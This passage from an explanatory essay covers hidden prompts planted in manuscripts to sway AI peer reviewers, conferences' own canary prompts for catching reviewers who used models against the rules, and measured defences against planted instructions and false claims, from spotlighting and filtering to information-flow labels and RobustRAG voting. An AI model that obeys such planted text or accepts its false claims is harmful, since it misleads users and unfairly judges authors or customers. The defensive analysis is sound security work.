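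These averages mostly describe sabotage, however. The models had initially accepted 82 to 98 per cent of the manuscripts, so the hidden text usually demanded a rejection, which few authors would want for their own work. Only 77 of the 720 cases tested a dishonest author's aim of turning a rejection into an acceptance. The four models' results for those cases add up to 58 successes (75 per cent) without the warning and 31 (40 per cent) with it. The warning nearly halved the success rate of self-promotion, although the researchers conclude that warnings don't meaningfully help. The sample is small, and Claude accounts for 12 of the 27 cases that the warning prevented. Each model assessed each manuscript only once per round, so some decisions might have changed without any hidden text.

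The models in both studies are now old. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, on 898 conference papers. They altered the font so that software extracted an instruction where a person would see ordinary words, such as a copyright notice, which meant that a search for white text would not find it. The instruction raised a substantial fraction of low-scoring papers to acceptance level, although its success varied sharply between model families. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that injected text strongly influenced every review system it tested on 50 rejected papers, including systems designed for peer review.

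An author can also gain from visible text. According to *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), AI reviewers respond to changes in presentation, such as a rewritten abstract or an improved list of contributions. Such revisions are a normal part of academic writing, and a clearer abstract may deserve a better score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, point out that a higher score for unchanged science doesn't by itself show whether the author manipulated the reviewer or presented the work more clearly. A conference that bans hidden instructions still can't ban authors from presenting their work well.

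### The "lazy reviewers" defence

A Waseda University professor who co-wrote one of the 17 papers told Nikkei that the hidden text was a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI. By this argument, the hidden text affects only reviewers who break that rule, and they are to blame for any distortion. A co-author of another paper, at the South Korean university KAIST, called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw the paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

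Lin replies that a genuine trap would contain a neutral or absurd request, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author. All 18 instructions he found favoured the author. They were also poor traps, because a positive review looks much the same whether a model or a person wrote it. Lin does not accuse every author of planned deception, because the near-identical wording suggests that some copied it from one another. He classifies planting such instructions as a "questionable research practice", a category less serious than fabricating data.

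ICML was stricter in July 2025. Its statement in *Publication Ethics* treats a hidden prompt as scientific misconduct if the author intended it to obtain a favourable review. It compares this to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer must not accept it. The organisers had found a handful of cases among accepted papers. They reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee but kept the papers in the programme, because the meeting was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. According to Li and colleagues, ICLR, another large conference, also classified hidden instructions as research misconduct in its 2026 policy.

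### Conferences plant text of their own

For 2026, ICML divided its reviewers between two policies. One banned language models entirely. The other, set out in ICML's *LLM Policy*, let reviewers give a submission to a model that met the conference's privacy requirements, so the organisers allowed untrusted manuscripts into the model's context.

To enforce the ban on the first group, the organisers adopted the authors' technique and hid an instruction in every submitted PDF, telling any model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew each pair at random from 170,000 phrases, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. In tests before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time.

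The phrases exposed 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model. A person checked every case, and the organisers put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers, whose reviewing duties were tied to those papers. This was the neutral trap that Lin had described, and it did not improve any author's score.

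The result is also rare evidence that planted text can pass through a model and then get past a real reader. In each of the 795 cases, someone submitted a review under their own name with the planted phrases still in it. The count can't measure how often reviewers overlook such text, because anyone who noticed the phrases could have removed them and escaped detection. The phrases were also harmless, and a reviewer who missed two odd expressions might still have noticed lavish praise for a weak paper.

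The organisers of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in manuscripts in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer initially rejected a paper because of them. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, which can make hidden text visible. He found the instructions in the first paper he was reviewing and assumed that its authors had planted them. He withdrew his objection after finding similar text in a second paper. The organisers now tell reviewers who notice the instructions not to penalise the paper, but a reviewer who doesn't ask may reject an honest author's paper for text that the conference inserted.

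### Asking less of the document

A developer who can't remove the document can still limit what the model decides from it. Lin describes a trial at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which every paper received a machine-written review as well as human ones. The machine-written review gave no score, so there was no score for a hidden instruction to raise. Similarly, a recruiter could ask a model which qualifications a CV lists and leave the choice of candidates to a person. The applicant should decide what the CV claims, but not whether the employer should believe it or offer the job.

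Ignoring the model's verdict and reading only its list of problems reduces the harm only partly, because planted text can also affect which problems the model reports. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, the hidden sentence praised the paper and recommended acceptance, but didn't tell the models to overlook anything. The share of reviews that identified every deliberate flaw in the paper's methods still fell from 56.3 to 25.6 per cent.

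## Marking, filtering and outvoting untrusted text

When an assistant has to read strangers' text, its developer can mark the text as outside material, remove the suspicious parts, track which outputs depend on it, or give each page one vote on the answer. Researchers designed many of these measures to stop assistants from following instructions in web pages, so good results against instructions are weak evidence that the measures work against misleading claims.

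### Seven defences against the same wrong result

Zhang and colleagues, the Amazon team behind the refund example, compared seven defences against directives and claims meant to cause the same result. In each of their 90 cases, the planted text is meant to cause one fixed result, such as an inflated refund, by giving the model one of six false beliefs. Attackers usually use directives to plant false beliefs about the objective, and claims to plant false beliefs about the state of the world or the meaning of an observation.

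The five models were GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model did 90 runs without planted text and 1,433 with it for each defence, and the same number with no defence. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded and, in the last column, the percentage of tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked. "All attacks" includes the three beliefs not shown and texts that combine several beliefs.

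| Defence | How it works | All attacks | Objective | Observation | State | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Spotlighting | Puts markers around outside text | 15.6 | 12.7 | 11.5 | 18.9 | 98.7 |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 98.5 |
| DRIFT, removal only | Deletes suspected injections | 6.6 | 2.4 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 98.0 |
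| DRIFT, full | Also checks each action against a plan | 7.0 | 2.5 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 88.9 |
| Progent | Allows only actions that fit a policy for the task | 15.4 | 12.4 | 13.2 | 18.1 | 74.9 |
| ARGUS | Requires supporting evidence for each change the agent makes | 9.8 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 12.3 | 78.9 |
| CaMeL | Requires key values to come from trusted fields | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 13.3 |

With no defence, claims and directives succeeded about equally often. State attacks succeeded 3.6 percentage points more often than objective attacks, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −3.4 to 10.9. The clearest gap appeared under DRIFT's removal step, which cut the success of objective attacks by more than four-fifths, state attacks by about a third and observation attacks by less than a quarter.

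The dispute over a used camera follows the same pattern. A plain order to refuse the refund worked on none of the five undefended models, but an invented report that the manufacturer's service centre had tested the camera and found no defect worked on three. The case is only an illustration, because each result comes from a single text and a longer text that combined several arguments worked on none of the models.

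The success rates might be higher for a question like the traveller's. Every request in the test named the source that settled the question, and when GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly resisted planted text, it cited that source about 99 per cent of the time. A traveller who asks for the best hotel doesn't name such a source, so the assistant has less reason to reject a planted claim.

### Delimiters and instruction ranking

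The easiest defenses to add change only the prompt and need no new model or extra step. Spotlighting puts delimiters around everything a tool returns and adds a note to the system instructions that the text between them is data. Sandwich leaves the text as it is and repeats the user's request after it. Agents completed slightly more of their tasks with these defenses than without them.

Spotlighting made almost no difference to state attacks, which succeeded in 18.9 per cent of runs with the markers and 18.6 per cent without. Sandwich, which repeats the user's request, more than halved the success rate of objective attacks but lowered that of state attacks only to 15.8 per cent. Repeating the request reminds the model that the user wants the dispute resolved, but a false refund total doesn't contradict that goal and appears to help achieve it.

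Training can strengthen the boundary between instructions and data. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy teaches a model to rank instructions by the role they arrive in, and two methods called StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune a model to ignore instructions in the data part of its input. This training has a clear target, which is the answer the model would have given without the planted instruction. There is no such target for planted claims, because a model trained to ignore every statement on a page could not use the page. The model would have to learn which statements to doubt, and delimiters don't show that.

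In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) altered the model's internal activations to stop it following planted instructions. He compared pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the model followed an embedded instruction, and took the average difference in activations as the direction associated with treating text as an instruction. The defence subtracts that direction from the activations at every token a tool returns. Across five open models, it reduced the share of successful attacks in the AgentDojo test suite from 10–49 per cent to 0.6–7.9 per cent.

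The method is meant to preserve the information in the text, so a false claim should pass through it. It gave only partial protection when planted text changed a value inside an otherwise legitimate action, the study's closest equivalent to an inflated refund. In those attacks, probes could detect the model's decision to accept the value only as the model wrote it, not while it read the tool's output.

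The scoring also largely omits misleading answers. Russinovich counts an attack as a compromise if the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool or puts the attacker's content in the targeted part of a call. Russinovich reports planted text that leaks into some other legitimate call separately and doesn't count it as a compromise. A defence could therefore have a compromise rate close to zero while users still read false statements.

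A prompt can rank sources as well as roles. Zhang and colleagues tested a general prompt, which ranked system settings first, then the user's instructions, then tool outputs. They also tested a specific prompt for each environment. The marketplace prompt, for example, ranked verified platform data above claims by buyers and sellers. The general prompt reduced average attack success from 17.0 to 12.8 per cent and the specific prompts reduced it to 8.9 per cent, with no loss of completed tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the specific prompts reduced it to 2.8 per cent.

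The main comparison leaves out these results because the prompts state the same rules the researchers had used to build the cases. The approach still suits questions for which someone can write a rule, though nobody can write one for choosing the best hotel in a city. For example, a developer could tell an assistant to take an airline's telephone number only from the airline's own website, even if other pages list a different one.

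### Filtering what the model reads

DRIFT's removal step uses a language model to find and delete text that conflicts with the user's request. In runs with GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed 78 to 85 per cent of attacks on the objective but only 26 to 34 per cent of attacks on observations and the state of the world. The claims that got past it were about as effective as with no defence.

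Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite the attacks for up to three rounds to evade a separate detector, but the objective attacks were still among the easiest to catch. An order to pay a different sum conflicts with the user's task however the attacker words it, whereas a false total looks much like a true one.

Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) proposed IntentGuard in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*. It makes a reasoning model list the instructions it plans to follow, traces each one to its place in the context, and masks any that came from an untrusted source. Because it checks what the model intends to do instead of looking for suspicious text, it avoids false alarms over harmless instructions, such as a professor's homework instructions in an email that the model is only summarising. In one web-browsing test against an attacker that adapted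 to the defence, it reduced attack success from 100 to 8.5 per cent. But IntentGuard would miss a planted claim that contains no instruction, such as "Hotel B is the finest in the city", even if it led the model to recommend Hotel B.

Other filters look for unnatural writing. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, is high for the strings of odd tokens that some automated attacks produce. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested three detectors of this type on 300 snippets containing their planted sentences and 300 ordinary snippets of similar length. The planted snippets were more fluent. Given one random snippet of each kind, the best detector would rate the planted one as more predictable 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

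A filter that discards high-perplexity text would therefore remove more honest forum comments than planted ones. Discarding low-perplexity text instead would penalise people who write clearly. The high-perplexity filter is suited to catching the token strings, but these almost never changed a recommendation in Yin and colleagues' product search, even with a guaranteed place in the results.

A language model could screen each snippet instead. The same researchers estimated that screening only pages the public can write to would add 7 to 11 per cent to their agents' model calls, and that screening every page would add 33 to 61 per cent. They did not measure the screening's accuracy. A small dedicated classifier would need less computation, but nobody has a labelled collection of planted and honest comments to train it on, and attackers would keep changing their style.

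A filter's mistaken deletions matter more when planted text is rare. DRIFT's filter removed legitimate text in 1.1 to 4.8 per cent of runs, which is low for a test where every run contained an attack. Suppose 1 in 100 real searches returned planted text, and a filter caught 80 per cent of it but deleted legitimate text in 2 per cent of all searches. In 10,000 searches, it would stop 80 attacks and damage 200 sets of results.

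### Filtering what the model writes

The finished answer is the last place to catch planted text. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov compared each report that named their invented brand with the report the agent wrote for the same question without interference. For Co-STORM, the average similarity was 0.857 out of a maximum of 1. Clean reports on different questions about the same topic scored 0.723 against one another. The pattern was the same for the other two agents and with a second measure of similarity, and the researchers conclude that this type of output filtering doesn't work.

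The comparison shows a little less than that, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions, with or without planted text. A fairer baseline would be two clean reports on the same question, which would measure how much an agent's answer varies by chance. The practical conclusion probably still holds, because one added sentence barely changes a 500-word report, and a live system would have no clean copy to compare it with.

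Checking only whether each recommended name also appears on a second, unrelated page might work better. The brands in that experiment did not exist, so a system making this check would have found nothing and could have dropped them. The check would stop an invented restaurant planted on one page, but not false praise for Hotel B, which is a real hotel with real listings.

### Checks on actions

Progent restricts what the agent may do after reading the text, but leaves the text itself unchanged. For each task, a model writes a policy that lists the permitted tools and the values they may take. Progent reduced average attack success only from 17.0 to 15.4 per cent, and the interval for the change includes zero. Agents also completed far fewer tasks under it. The full version of DRIFT adds similar restrictions to its removal step, but they did not lower attack success below what removal alone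 achieved.

In the runs with GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Progent and DRIFT blocked between 0 and 10 per cent of the harmful actions that the agents attempted. Their policies gave them little basis for blocking a wrong refund, because paying it uses the same tool as paying the right one. The correct amount was often unknown until the agent had read the records, so nobody could write it into the policy beforehand.

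ARGUS checks whether the evidence supports an action before allowing it. It performed better, but it treats any content as evidence unless it finds that content anomalous, so a well-written false claim can pass. All these checks also need an action to examine, and an assistant that recommends a hotel takes none beyond running searches.

### Integrity labels and the untrusted answer

Integrity labels replace judgements about wording with bookkeeping. The system tags each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and passes the tag on to everything it computes from that data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the standard rule, which security researchers have used since the 1970s. If z is derived from x and y, its label ℓ is the join of theirs:

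ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

With only two labels, the join is untrusted if either input is untrusted. A language model mixes all the text in its context, so its output takes the join of that text's labels.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system for AI agents that applies this rule. FIDES stores untrusted tool results in variables and gives the main model only the variables' names. If the task requires reading the text, a second model with no access to tools reads it. Before any consequential action, FIDES checks the labels and refuses to act if untrusted data influenced the choice. CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, has a similar design.

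The protection does not depend on how persuasive the planted text is. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement. In the Amazon test, CaMeL was the only defence that kept the success rates of planted claims and directives equally low.

Answers that people read are harder to protect than actions. Suppose the hotel search returns ten pages from the open web, all labelled untrusted. By the joining rule, any answer computed from them is also untrusted, whether or not anyone planted text in them. A policy that blocks untrusted answers would therefore stop the assistant from answering any question from the web, while one that checks only actions would let every answer through unchecked.

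Labelling more pages as trusted would still leave many answers labelled untrusted. If nine in ten web pages were trusted and a search returned ten at random, all ten would be trusted only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). The other 65 per cent of answers would carry the untrusted label, although most of them would have nothing wrong with them.

Costa and colleagues explicitly treat responses to the user as "inconsequential", so their system needs to check policies only before tool calls. They add that a developer can place checks elsewhere where this is not appropriate. In one of their examples, an agent summarises three emails and sends the user the summary in a chat message. The plan satisfies the policy because no untrusted text influenced the decision to send a message or the choice of recipient. A false statement in one of the emails can still appear in the summary.

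Kang and colleagues say that rule-based systems such as CaMeL offer little protection when an attacker only wants to put misinformation or a phishing link into an email summary. Zhang and colleagues add that labels do not show whether admitted content is true or whether its source has authority over the question.

FIDES can limit its second model to a short answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. Planted text can then influence only one bit, which is too little to carry a hidden order, so a policy may let the answer affect an action. But if a traveller asks whether to book Hotel B instead of Hotel A, one bit is enough for planted text to change the answer.

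The other refinement labels each piece of data with a list of everyone who could have written to it. When the system combines two pieces of data, it merges their lists. The label on the hotel answer would then include Hotel B's owner whenever the search had returned Hotel B's website. This is more informative than "untrusted", but the owner's name would appear whether or not the answer had been manipulated.

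Such lists could be more useful for single facts. An assistant could refuse to display an airline's telephone number unless only the airline could write to the page it came from. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the same principle to actions, by accepting each important value only from a source authorised to set it. Applying it to answers would have stopped the false helplines on hacked university sites, provided the developer's record of who could write to those sites was correct.

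Under CaMeL, agents completed only 13.3 per cent of their tasks when nobody attacked, even though the researchers wrote its policies for their own environments and labelled individual fields of each tool result. The attack rate may be low partly because the agents seldom finished their tasks. FIDES did much better on AgentDojo, perhaps because fewer of the tasks there depend on values in other people's text.

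### One page, one vote

Voting limits how much any one page can influence the final answer. The system shows the model each page separately, collects an answer for each, and reports the most common one. Each page gets one vote, however vivid its claims. An instruction on Hotel B's page to ignore the other pages doesn't change the answers from those pages, because the model never sees the pages together.

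For the hotel question, this restores the count of pages favouring each hotel, which ordinary retrieval loses. Seven pages favour Hotel A and three favour Hotel B. If the promoter makes one of the three more enthusiastic, the vote remains 7–3. To change the vote, the promoter has to rewrite pages that favour Hotel A. Rewriting one gives 6–4, rewriting two gives 5–5, and rewriting three puts Hotel B ahead.

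In general, suppose a pages favour Hotel A, b favour Hotel B, and an attacker turns k of Hotel A's pages into pages for Hotel B. Hotel A still wins if

a − k > b + k, which is the same as a − b > 2k

Hotel A stays ahead only if its original lead is more than twice the number of rewritten pages, because each rewrite moves one vote from Hotel A to the other side. A new page has the same effect if it pushes one of Hotel A's pages out of the ten. If it joins the list without displacing another page, it reduces Hotel A's lead by only one vote.

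The system can't observe k, the number of rewritten pages, but it can calculate how large a k each answer would survive. A 7–3 vote survives one rewritten page, and a 9–1 vote survives three. Close votes get little protection. If ten pages split 4–3–2–1 among four hotels, rewriting one page can move a vote from the leader to the runner-up, which then wins 4–3.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this idea in RobustRAG, which *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* describes as the first defence with a provable guarantee against planted passages. The paper states the voting rule in an equivalent form, requiring the leading answer's margin among the untouched passages to exceed the number of corrupted passages. Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions but fails on free text, because it would count "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" as different answers.

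They offered two ways around this. In the first, the system extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards those whose count falls below a threshold. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing any passage. In the second, the model predicts the next token separately from each passage, and the system adds up the probabilities, so no passage can add more than 1 to any token's total. When the leading token's margin is too small, the system can use the token the model would have written with no passages.

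On one set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71 per cent correctly without an attack, against 69 per cent for ordinary retrieval. For 38 per cent of the questions, the researchers could certify a correct answer whatever an attacker wrote in a limited number of passages, usually one in ten. RobustRAG also cut the success rate of known attacks, including planted false answers, from over 90 per cent to about 10. The researchers tested it with Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which are all now outdated, but the guarantee comes from the counting and should carry over to newer models. The guarantee covers claims and directives equally.

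The keyword method works better for questions with one right answer than for the traveller's question. If the threshold were three, "Hotel A" and "Hotel B" would both be kept. In the final step, the model receives the keywords in alphabetical order without their counts, so its choice between the hotels could not take the 7–3 vote into account.

### When the votes are not independent

The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls few of the pages. Xiang and colleagues argue that this is realistic for web search because an attacker is unlikely to compromise all the top results. They also note that no method can succeed from the passages alone unless the useful ones outnumber the malicious ones. But an attacker who can publish one convincing page can often publish several. The campaigns that spread false helplines used university sites, blogs and forums together, and each of these would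 get a vote.

Honest pages can also be compromised together. Suppose each of Hotel A's seven pages has a 1 per cent chance of being rewritten, and Hotel A loses its lead if two or more are. If the chances are independent, this will happen about 0.2 per cent of the time. If all seven are threads on one forum, and anyone who gets past its moderators can alter every one, the risk is 1 per cent, about five times as high. A system could allow one vote per site or per owner, though that would not detect sites that copied the same press release.

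Voting also works badly when one source has authority. If an airline's website gives the right telephone number and three planted pages give the same wrong one, the wrong number wins 3–1. Voting can also reject a true report that appears on only one page, such as the guest's warning about a step at the door of Hotel A's accessible bathroom, even if the system counts every page fairly.
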